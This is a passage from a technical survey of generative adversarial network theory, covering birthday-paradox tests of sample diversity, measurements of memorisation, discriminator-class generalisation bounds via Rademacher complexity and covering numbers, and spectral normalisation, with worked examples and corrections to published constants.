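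Another weakness of the test, noted in Borji's review *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018), is that the birthday theorem assumes equally likely outcomes. If one image has probability 10% and the other images never repeat, 20 draws contain a repeat about 61% of the time, and the estimated support is a few hundred images. Arora and Zhang acknowledge this and answer that such an imbalance would itself be a failure of training. That is reasonable, but the test then measures how often two draws agree, not how many images the generator can make. Their paper also has a theorem that uses the collision rate to set an upper limit on the number of images carrying nearly all the probability. The theorem can't hold without assuming that the probabilities are somewhat even, because one frequent image may cause all the collisions.

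The test also requires images sharp enough to compare. Samples from variational autoencoders, an older kind of generator, were too blurry for a person to decide whether two faces were the same. With a DCGAN trained on three million bedroom photographs, 43 of 900 samples were corrupted images with an identical noise pattern, and these formed the most similar pairs. Even the closest pairs of clean images did not look alike, so the test gave no estimate.

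Other groups had to choose their own definition of a duplicate. *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) replaces the human judge with FaceNet, a network that recognises whether two pictures show the same face, and estimates a support size of about 60,000 for a GAN trained on 20,000 images. Two different photographs of one person can count as duplicates under that rule, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the others. *Estimating the Support Size of GANs for High Energy Physics* applies the test to a GAN that simulates particle detector readings, and defines duplicates by the shape of the particle shower. The estimate is 400 for the GAN and over 4,000 for data from the conventional simulation. The second figure is a useful control because it shows how much repetition there is, under the same rule, in the data that the GAN should imitate. The physicists still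 consider the definition of a duplicate the method's biggest limitation.

### Repetition and copying in recent measurements

The GANs in those experiments date from 2015 to 2017. In *The Vendiscope*, Pasarkar and Dieng (2025) made a larger comparison, searching for near-duplicates among 50,000 samples from each of 13 generators trained on CIFAR-10, including GANs, diffusion models, autoencoders and flow models. They counted two images as near-duplicates if the cosine similarity of their features exceeded 0.9. The models whose pictures people most often mistook for real ones also produced the most near-duplicates, while the models that produced none made worse pictures. A lack of near-duplicates is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned the distribution well, since a generator of noise would also produce few or none. Some of the repetition may also come from CIFAR-10 itself, in which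 they found 955 near-duplicate images even at the stricter threshold of 0.95.

On the separate question of copying, the evidence favours GANs. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, trained small generators on subsets of CIFAR-10. They counted a sample as a copy if its distance to some training image was less than a quarter of the typical spacing between real images. Thirteen GANs and variational autoencoders, trained on between 50 and 50,000 images, produced no copies. Diffusion models copied heavily when trained on few images. Of 500 samples, 483 were copies with 100 training images, 401 with 200 and 103 with 500. With 1,000 images, between 2 and 6 were copies at the standard length of training, and with 2,000 or more there were none.

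Majhi and Bagchi also show that older tests raise false alarms. One common test measures whether samples lie closer to training images than to held-out ones. It flagged 3 of the 13 models that had copied nothing, because a model's samples can lie closer to its training images without reproducing any of them.

The memorising generator of Lemma 1 thus did not appear in these GANs, even with only 50 training images. The criterion works on pixels, so it could miss a blurred or slightly shifted copy. The result also does not contradict Corollary 3.2, because a generator can produce only a small number of distinct images without copying any from the training set.

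### Discriminators designed for a class of generators

Discriminators strong enough to measure the Wasserstein distance need impossibly large samples, and weaker ones can't detect when a generator's output lacks variety. Bai, Ma and Risteski (2018), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, reply that a discriminator class only has to be strong against the distributions the generator can produce.

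They call this property restricted approximability. For all distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$ in the generator class $\mathcal G$, the neural net distance must lie between two increasing functions of the Wasserstein distance, typically

$$W(\mu,\nu)^{a}\;\lesssim\; d_{\mathcal F}(\mu,\nu)\;\lesssim\; W(\mu,\nu),\qquad 1\le a\le2,$$

where $\lesssim$ hides constants that may depend on the dimension. The left inequality is the one that fails for general distributions. If it holds on $\mathcal G$, a small neural net distance forces a small Wasserstein distance, and a generator that drops much of the data can't go unnoticed. The finite sample of Corollary 3.2 is no counterexample as long as it lies outside $\mathcal G$.

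Gaussians show how much this can reduce the sample size needed. The discriminators here are single neurons, $x\mapsto\max(0,v\cdot x+b)$, with $\|v\|\le1$ and a bounded offset $b$. Bai and colleagues prove that on Gaussians with bounded means the resulting distance is at most $W$ and at least a constant times $W/\sqrt k$, if the variances are equal in all directions. The Rademacher complexity falls like $1/\sqrt n$ when the variances are of the size used in Lemma 1. A Gaussian that matches the training data well in this distance is then within order $\sqrt{k/n}$ of the truth in Wasserstein distance, so a sample somewhat larger than the dimension is enough. By Lemma 1, the sample itself is still 1.1 away from the truth in Wasserstein distance, but the learner outputs a Gaussian rather than a set of points, and a Gaussian is determined by its mean and covariance. Bai and colleagues prove similar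 results for mixtures of Gaussians and for exponential families, where the discriminators are linear functions of the sufficient statistics.

For neural generators they assume invertible layers, with bounds on how far each weight matrix can stretch or shrink a vector. The best discriminator would be $f=\log\mu-\log\nu$, the difference of the log-densities, because

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]-\mathbb{E}_\nu[f]=\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\nu)+\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|\mu).$$

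A network with slightly more layers than the generator can compute this $f$. It inverts the generator to recover the noise, whose density is known, and corrects for the change in volume. The weight matrices contribute only a constant to the correction, which the network includes in its last offset. The neural net distance is then at least the sum of the two divergences. That sum is at least a constant times $W(\mu,\nu)^2$, since the generator turns Gaussian noise into data without stretching it too far.

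Their Corollary 4.4 combines this with a sampling bound. If the true distribution belongs to the generator class and training reaches an expected distance $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ between samples, then with high probability

$$W(\mu,\nu)\lesssim\left(\varepsilon_{\text{train}}+\sqrt{\frac{k^4\log n}{n}}\right)^{1/2},$$

for noise with standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. This grows only polynomially with the dimension, which is a great improvement on Lemma 1. It is still enormous for images. With $k=3072$ and the hidden constants set to 1, the sampling term drops below 1 only at about $3\times10^{15}$ training images, and once it dominates, halving the Wasserstein bound takes about 16 times as much data.

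Invertible generators fill the whole space, whereas researchers often assume that images lie near a surface of much lower dimension. For generators that map low-dimensional noise one-to-one onto such a surface, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is usually infinite. Bai and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a little Gaussian noise to both distributions and optimising the amount of noise together with the discriminator. The new distance again bounds the Wasserstein distance from above, and the required sample size is again polynomial in $k$.

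The theorem depends heavily on the choice of generator class. The limit on shrinking prevents a network from mapping its noise to only a few points, so it rules out by assumption the collapse that Corollary 3.2 allows. Ordinary image generators have no such limit. The theorem also requires the generator class to contain the true distribution, and Bai and colleagues take earlier experiments with invertible generators as a sign that no invertible network produces real images.

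Their experiments test whether ordinary discriminators have the property anyway. They trained Wasserstein GANs with two hidden layers of 50 units on points from a circle and from a spiral in the plane. During training they computed the Wasserstein distance and, with a separate discriminator trained from scratch, the neural net distance. Both distances fell together, and after 10,000 steps the generated curves were very close to the true ones. From this they conjecture that GANs lack diversity because training fails to minimise the objective, not because the objective cannot detect missing variety. As support, they note that a well-trained discriminator can often tell a finished GAN's output from real data, which could not happen at the minimum. However, the Wasserstein distance itself generalises well in two dimensions, so these results are little evidence about the high-dimensional case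 in which Lemma 1 applies.

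## Zhang and colleagues (2018): weight norms and the choice of discriminator size

In their 2018 conference paper, Zhang and colleagues study how the size of the discriminator class affects generalisation and the ability to tell distributions apart. They bound the sampling error by the Rademacher complexity of the discriminators, which they control first using the number of parameters and then using the size of the weights. They also show what a small neural net distance implies about two stronger measures, the bounded-Lipschitz distance (a close relative of the Wasserstein distance) and the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

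### A bound without the generator class

Theorem 3.1 is the Rademacher bound derived above. For discriminators with outputs between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$, the excess distance is at most $4R_n(\mathcal F)+2\Delta\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)/n}+\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\varepsilon$ is again the optimisation error. The bound does not depend on the generator class $\mathcal G$. In classification, a richer class of candidates makes overfitting easier because each classifier has its own loss function, and we must estimate every mean loss accurately from the data. Candidate generators, by contrast, all share one set of estimates, the mean of each discriminator on the real data. If those means are accurate, we can compare any number of generators safely.

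As before, this requires exact means over the generator's output, because with a finite noise sample the composite class enters again. It also requires measuring the error with the same discriminators used in training. By that measure, even a generator that returns random training images can have a small error, and detecting the overfitting would require a stronger distance.

The same theorem covers discriminators other than networks. For example, some GANs use the functions of norm at most 1 in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a space of functions built from a fixed measure of similarity between two inputs. If each input's similarity to itself is at most 1, Corollary 3.4 bounds the excess distance by $(4+2\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)})/\sqrt n+\varepsilon$. For 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the first term is 0.089 in any dimension. Zhang and colleagues note that an earlier analysis of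 this case, by Dziugaite, Roy and Ghahramani in 2015, does include the complexity of the generator class, so bounds that use the generator's structure might be sharper.

### Where a constant linear in p comes from

Corollary 3.3 concerns a class with $p$ parameters, each between −1 and 1, in which moving the parameter vector by a distance $s$ changes the output by at most $\Lambda s$. It bounds the complexity term of the theorem, $4R_n(\mathcal F)$, by

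$$\frac{16\sqrt{2\pi}\;p\,\Lambda}{\sqrt n}.$$

This looks much worse than the parameter-counting theorem of Arora and colleagues, where the gap grows like $\sqrt p$ and $\Lambda$ appears only in a logarithm. The difference comes from one step of the proof. A grid with spacing $2r/\sqrt p$ in every coordinate comes within $r$ of each point of the parameter cube and has about $(\sqrt p/r)^p$ points. Zhang and colleagues put the logarithm of this number into Dudley's integral and integrate up to $\sqrt p$, the distance from the centre of the cube to a corner. Substituting $r=\sqrt p\,e^{-\tau}$ gives

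$$\int_0^{\sqrt p}\sqrt{p\log(\sqrt p/r)}\,dr=\sqrt p\cdot\sqrt p\int_0^\infty\sqrt\tau\,e^{-\tau}d\tau=\frac{\sqrt\pi}{2}\,p .$$

One factor of $\sqrt p$ comes from the size of the grid and the other from the radius of the cube. The constant $\Lambda$ converts distances between parameters into distances between functions, so it multiplies the result.

The integral runs further than it has to. However far apart two parameter vectors are, every discriminator lies within $\Delta$ of the zero function, so a cover of radius $\Delta$ needs only one member. Stopping the integral at that radius, with the same grid, gives

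$$4R_n(\mathcal F)\le48\,\Delta\sqrt{\frac{p\,\big(1+\log(\Lambda\sqrt p/\Delta)\big)}{n}}\qquad(\Lambda\sqrt p\ge\Delta),$$

which restores both the $\sqrt p$ and the logarithm. The next table compares the sample sizes that bring the excess distance below 0.1 for $p=1000$ and $\Delta=1$, leaving aside the optimisation error. The last row uses a single cover with Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound.

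| Argument | $\Lambda=1$ | $\Lambda=1000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Corollary 3.3 | 160 billion | $1.6\times10^{17}$ |
| The same integral, stopped at $\Delta$ | 1 billion | 2.6 billion |
| Single cover | 9 million | 15 million |

The linear dependence on $p$ is therefore an artefact of the proof, and any parameter-counting argument avoids it by using the bound on the outputs. As with the toy class $x\mapsto ax$, the most elementary argument gives the smallest constants.

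### A cover built from weight norms

A parameter count does not depend on the size of the weights. Corollary A.2 takes their size into account by using a cover that Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) constructed for image classifiers in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*. They cover the outputs that a network can produce on the $n$ training examples rather than its weights.

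The cover depends on two norms of each weight matrix. The spectral norm, bounded by $s_i$ for layer $i$, is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The (2,1) norm, bounded by $b_i$, is the sum of the lengths of the neurons' incoming weight vectors. Here, the distance between two versions of a layer is the root-mean-square distance between their output vectors over the training examples.

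For a single layer the proof uses a sampling argument due to Bernard Maurey. Before the activation function, the layer's output is a sum of elementary pieces. Each piece passes one input coordinate to one neuron, and its coefficient is the weight on that connection times the typical size of the coordinate. After scaling every piece to size 1, a layer with at most $w$ inputs and $w$ neurons has at most $2w^2$ pieces, counting both signs. If the inputs have length at most $B$ and the layer has (2,1) norm at most $b$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the absolute coefficients add up to at most $Bb$. (Adding pairs of opposite pieces brings the total to exactly $Bb$.)

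Now draw $q$ pieces at random, each with probability proportional to its coefficient, and multiply their average by $Bb$. The expected value of the result is exactly the layer's output, and the mean squared error is at most $B^2b^2/q$. At least one selection of $q$ pieces must do as well as the average, so some selection lies within $Bb/\sqrt q$ of the output. Taking $q=\lceil B^2b^2/r^2\rceil$ makes this error at most $r$. There are at most $(2w^2)^q$ selections, and hence

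$$\log N(r)\le\left\lceil\frac{B^2b^2}{r^2}\right\rceil\log(2w^2).$$

For $Bb/r=10$ and $w=1000$, the right side is about 1,450, although the layer has a million weights. For a grid with only two values per weight, the logarithm of the number of grid points would be about 693,000.

To cover a whole network, Bartlett and colleagues work forwards through the layers. They take each member of the first layer's cover, apply the activation function, treat the result as the data for the second layer, and cover that layer's outputs in turn. The sizes of the covers multiply, so their logarithms add. An error $r_i$ at layer $i$ grows by at most the spectral norm of each later layer, because the ReLU activation $\max(u,0)$ never increases a distance. The final error is therefore at most $\sum_i r_i\prod_{j>i}s_j$. Likewise, the inputs to layer $i$ have length at most $B\prod_{j<i}s_j$. Choosing the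 $r_i$ to minimise the total size for a final error of $r$ yields

$$\log N(r)\le\frac{S^2\log(2w^2)}{r^2}\left(\sum_{i=1}^L\Big(\frac{b_i}{s_i}\Big)^{2/3}\right)^{3},\qquad S=B\prod_{i=1}^L s_i .$$

The square root of this bound is proportional to $1/r$, so Dudley's integral contributes only a logarithm. Write $Q$ for $S\sqrt{\log(2w^2)}$ times the sum to the power $3/2$. For discriminators with outputs between −1 and 1 and $\sqrt n\ge3Q$, Corollary A.2 bounds the excess distance by

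$$\frac{48\,Q}{\sqrt n}\left(1+\log\frac{\sqrt n}{3Q}\right)+6\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{n}}+\varepsilon .$$

### The quantity that replaces p

In this formula, $\big(\sum_i(b_i/s_i)^{2/3}\big)^3$ replaces the parameter count $p$, and its size depends on the structure of the weight matrices. The ratio $b_i/s_i$ lies between 1 and $w$. It equals 1 if only one neuron in the layer has non-zero weights, and $w$ if a square matrix preserves all lengths. For a large square matrix of independent Gaussian weights, which is similar to a typical starting point for training, it is about $w/2$. The replacement for $p$ therefore ranges from $L^3$ to $L^3w^2$, while $p$ is about $Lw^2$.

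For example, a network with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and one output has 20,100 weights. If its two large matrices look random, the quantity that replaces $p$ is about 22,300. If they have rank one and rows of equal length, it is about 1,090. So the weight norms improve on the parameter count only for matrices that are far from random. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) writes the bound with the depth and the square root of the width as explicit factors, which makes this dependence on network size easier to see.

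One can reduce $b_i$ by measuring each matrix from a fixed reference matrix instead of from zero. Bartlett and colleagues suggest the identity for residual networks, whose layers add a correction to their input. The starting weights are another possible reference, and would help if training moved them only a little.

The drawback is that the product of spectral norms now multiplies the whole bound, whereas $\Lambda$ was inside a logarithm. Ten layers with spectral norm 2 make the bound 1,024 times as large as ten layers with spectral norm 1. Bartlett and colleagues prove that the Rademacher complexity of such networks grows with this product. Their lower bound doesn't contain the (2,1) norms, so it doesn't settle whether those terms are necessary.

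For classifiers, dividing by the margin, the amount by which the correct class's score exceeds the next highest, can offset large weights. In experiments with AlexNet, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, the product of spectral norms kept growing during training after the gap between test and training error had levelled off, and dividing by the margin cancelled this growth. A discriminator in a Wasserstein GAN has no such margin. Multiplying all its outputs by ten multiplies both the distance and the bound by ten, so one has to judge the bound against the size of the distances the discriminator class can produce.

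Zhang and colleagues suggest that Corollary A.2 may explain the success of spectral normalisation, which holds every layer's spectral norm at 1. This normalisation reduces $S$ to $B$, but it places no useful limit on the ratios $b_i/s_i$.

### One neuron separates any two distributions

The smallest discriminator that Zhang and colleagues consider is a single ReLU neuron, $x\mapsto\max(v\cdot x+b,0)$, where the vector of all its parameters has length 1. For data in the unit ball, Corollary 3.2 bounds the excess distance by

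$$\frac{4\sqrt2+4\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt n}+\varepsilon .$$

With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the first term is 0.126 in any dimension. The proof doesn't need a cover because, by a standard lemma, the ReLU doesn't raise the complexity above that of linear functions.

Even so, this class gives a positive distance between any two different distributions on the ball. This follows from Theorem 2.2. If every discriminator has the same mean under two distributions, so does every linear combination of discriminators and every function that such combinations approximate uniformly. Linear combinations of ReLU neurons are networks with one hidden layer, which can approximate every continuous function on the ball. Two distributions that give every continuous function the same mean are equal. The converse also holds on a closed and bounded set. If linear combinations of the discriminators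 and constants cannot uniformly approximate some continuous function, then the class fails to separate some pair of different distributions.

The linear discriminators $x\mapsto ax$ fail in this way because they give distance 0 between a distribution with half its weight at 0 and half at 1 and a distribution concentrated at ½. A single neuron whose output starts to rise at ½ has a positive mean under the first distribution and mean 0 under the second, and the resulting distance is 0.22. Theorem 2.5 shows that if the distance tends to 0 along a sequence of generators, the mean of every bounded continuous function under those generators converges to its mean under the true distribution.

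This guarantee concerns the limit and leaves open how small the distance must be before two distributions are close in a stronger sense.

### The variation norm

To answer that, Zhang and colleagues measure how hard it is to build a test function out of discriminators. Suppose that $g=a_0+\sum_i a_if_i$ with every $f_i$ in $\mathcal F$. The constant makes no difference, and each $f_i$ contributes at most $|a_i|\,d_{\mathcal F}(\mu,\nu)$ to the difference between the two means of $g$. The variation norm $\|g\|_{\mathcal F}$ is the smallest possible value of $\sum_i|a_i|$ over all such ways of writing $g$ (strictly, the infimum), and

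$$\big|\mathbb E_\mu[g]-\mathbb E_\nu[g]\big|\le\|g\|_{\mathcal F}\;d_{\mathcal F}(\mu,\nu).$$

Many functions have no exact representation of this kind. For such a function $g$, let $e(t)$ be the smallest error in approximating $g$ by a combination with variation norm at most $t$. Replacing $g$ by the approximation changes its expectation by at most $e(t)$ under each distribution, so the difference between the expectations of $g$ under $\mu$ and $\nu$ is at most $2e(t)+t\,d_{\mathcal F}(\mu,\nu)$ for every $t$. Increasing $t$ can reduce the approximation error, but it gives the neural net distance more weight in the bound.

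The bounded-Lipschitz distance is the largest difference in mean over functions whose values lie between −1 and 1 and whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Bach (2014), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, proved that ReLU neurons approximate such functions with error of order $t^{-2/(k+1)}$, up to a logarithm. Balancing this against $t\,d_{\mathcal F}$ gives

$$d_{\mathrm{BL}}(\mu,\nu)\lesssim d_{\mathcal F}(\mu,\nu)^{2/(k+3)} .$$

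In dimension $k = 10$, a neural net distance of 0.01 thus guarantees only that the bounded-Lipschitz distance is at most about 0.49, with the hidden constants set to 1. If the generator class contains the true distribution and training reaches the minimum, the neural net distance falls like $n^{-1/2}$, and the bound on the bounded-Lipschitz distance falls like $n^{-1/(k+3)}$. For $k = 10$, halving the bound on the bounded-Lipschitz distance takes about 8,000 times as much data.

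The slow rate comes mainly from asking for accuracy on all Lipschitz functions at once, rather than from the single neuron. Even training directly on the bounded-Lipschitz distance gives only the rate $n^{-1/k}$ already found for Lipschitz functions. Bach's results imply a much better rate for simpler test functions. If $g$ is Lipschitz but depends on the data only through one weighted sum of the coordinates, its approximation error falls like $1/t$, up to a logarithm, with a constant that doesn't depend on $k$. Its mean under the trained generator then converges at the rate $n^{-1/4}$ in every dimension.

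Restricting the distributions also helps. For the Gaussians that Bai and colleagues study, the distance measured with single neurons is smaller than the Wasserstein distance by at most a factor of order $\sqrt k$. They explain that some such gap is unavoidable because a neuron depends on the data only through its projection onto one direction. When the Gaussians have equal variance in all directions, the distance along any one direction can be smaller than the full distance by that factor.

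### Width and depth

A single neuron is enough to separate all distributions, so the reason to use a larger discriminator is to make the distance stronger. Zhang and colleagues observe that a larger class lowers the variation norm of every test function, and that adding neurons can do this even when the set of linear combinations stays the same.

For networks with one hidden layer, however, extra width may only rescale the distance. If a discriminator adds up $h$ neurons from the class above, each with an output weight between −1 and 1, it maximises the difference of means by using the best single neuron $h$ times. The distance is then exactly $h$ times the single-neuron distance. The variation norms shrink by the same factor, and so does the advantage of a larger distance. If the absolute output weights add up to at most 1, the distance is the same as for one neuron, whatever the width.

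In this setting, the number of neurons is a poor measure of a discriminator's strength. Adding a second hidden layer makes it stronger, because neurons in that layer can respond to combinations of features that no single neuron in the first layer computes. A wide layer may make it easier for training to find a good discriminator, but these distances don't take that into account.

### Kullback–Leibler divergence and likelihood

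For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the relevant test function is the log-density ratio, $\log\mu-\log\nu$. Its mean under $\mu$ minus its mean under $\nu$ is the sum of the two divergences, $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\nu)+\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|\mu)$. Bai and colleagues use this identity in their result for invertible generators. If the log-density ratio has a finite variation norm, both divergences are small whenever the neural net distance is small.

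Corollary 3.5 assumes that every generator has a positive density and lets $V$ be the largest variation norm of $\log\nu-\log\mu$ over the generator class. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\hat\nu)\le V\left(4R_n(\mathcal F)+2\Delta\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{n}}+\Delta\inf_{\nu\in\mathcal G}\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\nu)}+\varepsilon\right).$$

(The printed statement omits the 2 under the last square root, but the proof gives it.) Enlarging the generator class can bring the best generator closer to the true distribution, but it can also raise $V$, because the discriminators must then represent more log-density ratios.

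The log density ratio becomes hard to represent when distributions are narrow. For two Gaussians on the line with standard deviation 0.01 and means 0.01 apart, it is a straight line of slope 100. Halving the standard deviation raises the slope to 400. If images lie on a low-dimensional surface, their distribution has no density and the corollary doesn't apply.

The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\hat\nu)$ is also how far the generator's expected log-likelihood on new data falls below the best possible value. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer the corollary as an explanation for why two groups found in 2017 that likelihood often got worse as a GAN's training loss improved. If $V$ is huge or infinite, the theorem allows the likelihood to be poor even when the training loss is good.

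They tested this idea on two small problems in the plane, each with 100,000 training points and 1,000 test points. The first distribution was an elongated Gaussian, which the generator could represent exactly. They trained two Wasserstein GANs, one with 500 ReLU neurons as its discriminator and one with quadratic polynomials. The log-density ratio of two Gaussians is a quadratic polynomial, so the second discriminator satisfies the condition of the corollary. In both cases the training loss went to zero and the test likelihood rose steadily, but the quadratic discriminator gave a higher likelihood and a better generator. Maximising the likelihood directly gave a similar result and converged faster.

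The second distribution was a mixture of eight narrow Gaussians arranged on a circle, each with standard deviation 0.014. The generator was also a mixture of eight Gaussians, and the discriminator was a network with four hidden layers. The generated points became almost indistinguishable from the real ones, and the training loss kept improving, but the test log-likelihood fluctuated widely and was $-\infty$ more than half the time.

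Direct maximum likelihood reached a log-likelihood of about 2.7, compared with about 2.0 for the GAN, but it failed to recover all eight components and its samples were visibly worse. The true distribution would have a log-likelihood of about 3.6, so neither method was close to the optimum. Flow-GAN, which adds the likelihood to the GAN objective, made the two criteria agree but also missed part of the distribution.

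These experiments fit the explanation well, especially the advantage of the quadratic discriminator. They are too small to show that narrow densities cause the same behaviour in image generators, where training problems could also contribute.

### Other GAN objectives

Theorem 3.1 covers differences of means, but the original GAN and many variants minimise an f-divergence, which averages a convex function of the ratio between two densities. Zhang and colleagues write the training objective as a difference of means minus a penalty on the discriminator. The penalty depends only on the generated distribution, so it does not change when the real distribution is replaced by its sample. The bound therefore holds with the same terms. Only the failure probability doubles, from $\delta$ to $2\delta$, because the class may no longer contain $-f$ along with $f$, and the proof must bound deviations in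 each direction separately.

*Statistical Error Bounds for GANs with Nonlinear Objective Functionals* (2024) extends this approach to the (f,Γ)-divergences, a family that combines f-divergences with a restricted class Γ of discriminators. It accounts for the finite number of noise samples, so its bounds contain the Rademacher complexity of the composite class as well as that of the discriminators. It also covers distributions with unbounded support, such as Gaussians, which violate the assumption that inputs lie in a ball.

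Hasan and Sang (2025), in *f-divergence Analysis of Generative Adversarial Network*, bound the total variation distance and several divergences for the general objective of Arora and colleagues, which has a function $\phi$ in place of the logarithm. Their sampling terms are of order $\sqrt{\log n/n}$ and $\sqrt{\log m/m}$ and hold almost surely. Their result for total variation and Kullback–Leibler divergence also contains an approximation error for the log-density ratio and the constant $2\phi(\tfrac12)$, neither of which shrinks with more data. The total variation distance is at most 1, and the theorem bounds four times its square. For $\phi(t)=t$ the constant is 1, so the theorem can never show that the distance is below ½.

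## Jiang and colleagues (2019): spectral norms and depth

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Networks under Spectrum Control*, bound the excess distance for discriminators whose layers have bounded spectral norms. They wanted to explain the success of spectral normalisation, a common way of stabilising GAN training. If no layer can lengthen a vector, their bound grows only with the square root of the depth, up to a logarithmic factor. They prove it by counting parameters, using an explicit formula for how far a change in the weights can move the output.

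### Spectral normalisation

A matrix turns the unit sphere into an ellipsoid. The half-lengths of its axes are the matrix's singular values, and the largest singular value is the spectral norm. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, proposed dividing every weight matrix of the discriminator by its spectral norm. Since the ReLU never increases a distance, the whole network then has Lipschitz constant at most 1.

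Computing singular values exactly after every update would be slow, so Jiang and colleagues use power iteration. Repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix $W$ and its transpose turns it towards the direction that $W$ stretches most, and one such multiplication per update is enough in practice. The estimate has the form $u\cdot Wv$ with unit vectors $u$ and $v$, so it never exceeds the true norm. Dividing $W$ by it therefore gives a matrix with a spectral norm of 1 or slightly more.

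An older method, weight normalisation, fixes the length of each row of a weight matrix, and therefore the sum of its squared singular values. Under that constraint, the matrix can stretch a vector the most when only one singular value is nonzero. Miyato and colleagues argue that this pushes the discriminator to rely on very few features. Spectral normalisation limits only the largest singular value, so the others can take any value up to that limit.

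### From weight changes to output changes

The discriminator is $D(x)=W_L\,\sigma(W_{L-1}\cdots\sigma(W_1x))$. The activation $\sigma$ has Lipschitz constant at most 1 and maps 0 to 0, inputs have length at most $B$, and $W_i$ has spectral norm at most $s_i$. Layer $i$ multiplies a vector's length by at most $s_i$, so $|D(x)|\le S=B\prod_i s_i$.

Now compare two networks with weights $W_i$ and $W_i'$. For two layers,

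$$W_2\sigma(W_1x)-W_2'\sigma(W_1'x)=(W_2-W_2')\,\sigma(W_1x)+W_2'\big(\sigma(W_1x)-\sigma(W_1'x)\big).$$

The first term on the right has length at most $\|W_2-W_2'\|\,s_1B$, and the second at most $s_2\,\|W_1-W_1'\|\,B$, where $\|\cdot\|$ is the spectral norm of a matrix. A deeper network works the same way if one replaces its layers one at a time. When only layer $i$ changes, its input has length at most $B\prod_{j<i}s_j$, and the later layers stretch the resulting error by at most $\prod_{j>i}s_j$. Adding up the steps gives the telescoping inequality

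$$|D(x)-D'(x)|\le\sum_{i=1}^L\frac{S}{s_i}\,\|W_i-W_i'\| .$$

With ten layers and $B=1$, changing every matrix by 0.01 in spectral norm moves the output by at most 0.1 if all the spectral norms are 1. If they are all 2, the inequality allows a change of 51.

### A cover for every matrix

Approximating each $W_i$ within $t_i=rs_i/(LS)$ is enough to approximate $D$ within $r$, because each term of the sum is then at most $r/L$. A $w \times w$ matrix is a point in a $w^2$-dimensional space, and the matrices with spectral norm at most $s_i$ form a ball in that space.

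As Long and Sedghi (2019), in *Generalization bounds for deep convolutional neural networks*, show, the volume argument that Arora and colleagues apply to parameter vectors holds for any norm. At most $(1+2s_i/t_i)^{w^2}$ matrices therefore cover layer $i$. Substituting $t_i$ makes $s_i$ cancel, and every layer has the same count, $(1+2LS/r)^{w^2}$. Combining every choice for one layer with every choice for the others multiplies the counts:

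$$N(r)\le\left(1+\frac{2LS}{r}\right)^{w^2L},\qquad \log N(r)\le w^2L\,\log\left(1+\frac{2LS}{r}\right).$$

The original proof, given in full in the preprint *On Computation and Generalization of GANs with Spectrum Control*, has $\sqrt w$ in place of the 2.

The rest is Dudley's integral from $\alpha$ to $S$. The integrand is largest at the lower end, so one can replace it everywhere by its value there. With $\alpha=1/n$,

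$$R_n\le\frac4n+12\,S\sqrt{\frac{w^2L\,\log(1+2LSn)}{n}} .$$

Inserting this into the Rademacher bound for the excess distance gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$d_{\mathcal F}(\mu,\hat\nu)-\inf_{\nu\in\mathcal G}d_{\mathcal F}(\mu,\nu)\le48\,S\sqrt{\frac{w^2L\,\log(1+2LSn)}{n}}+\frac{16}{n}+2S\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{n}}+\varepsilon .$$

This is Theorem 3.2 when the objective is a plain difference of means. If the objective passes the output through further functions (such as a sigmoid) with combined Lipschitz constant $\ell$, every term except the optimisation error $\varepsilon$ is multiplied by $\ell$.

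The printed theorem has $\sqrt{wn}\,LS$ inside the logarithm. Its proof constructs a cover using the largest-difference distance, but then applies a version of Dudley's integral whose distance sums squared differences over the sample. These two distances can differ by a factor of $\sqrt n$. Correcting the mismatch changes only the logarithm.

Since $w^2L$ is roughly the number of weights, the theorem is essentially the parameter-counting bound of Arora and colleagues, with $p=w^2L$ and outputs as large as $S$. It adds an explicit value for the Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$.

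Jiang and colleagues say their result improves on that of Zhang and colleagues by a factor exponential in the depth. Most of that factor comes from the assumptions. Zhang and colleagues let every weight range from −1 to 1, and a matrix filled with ones has spectral norm $w$, so $\Lambda$ can be of order $w^L$. For that class of networks, $S$ can be as large as $Bw^L$, and the bound in Theorem 3.2 also grows exponentially. If all spectral norms are at most 1, $\Lambda$ is at most $B\sqrt L$, and the older formula becomes polynomial in the depth, of order $Bw^2L^{3/2}/\sqrt n$. Using the bound on the outputs in Dudley's integral improves this to $Bw\sqrt L/\sqrt n$, up to a logarithmic factor.

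### Is the dependence on depth really exponential?

If every spectral norm is at most 1, then $S\le B$, and doubling the depth roughly doubles the required sample. If the norms are $1+c$, $S$ can reach $B(1+c)^L$. For $c=0.1$, going from 10 layers to 20 multiplies the required sample by about 13. Jiang and colleagues conclude that in this case GANs "cannot generalize with polynomial number of samples". An upper bound can't show that, because a large value means only that this proof doesn't guarantee a small gap.

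For discriminators with bounded outputs, a small change to the proof removes the exponential growth. The paper's own definition of the distance assumes outputs between 0 and 1, as a sigmoid produces. Subtracting ½ leaves every difference of means unchanged and puts the outputs between −½ and ½, so Dudley's integral can stop at ½ instead of $S$. For a plain difference of means, the main term becomes

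$$24\sqrt{\frac{w^2L\,\log(1+2LSn)}{n}},$$

and $S$ now appears only inside the logarithm, where $(1+c)^L$ contributes $L\log(1+c)$. The table shows how many times more data each version requires when the spectral norms are 1.1 instead of 1, for $B=1$. The third column ignores the logarithm, and the last evaluates it at a million samples.

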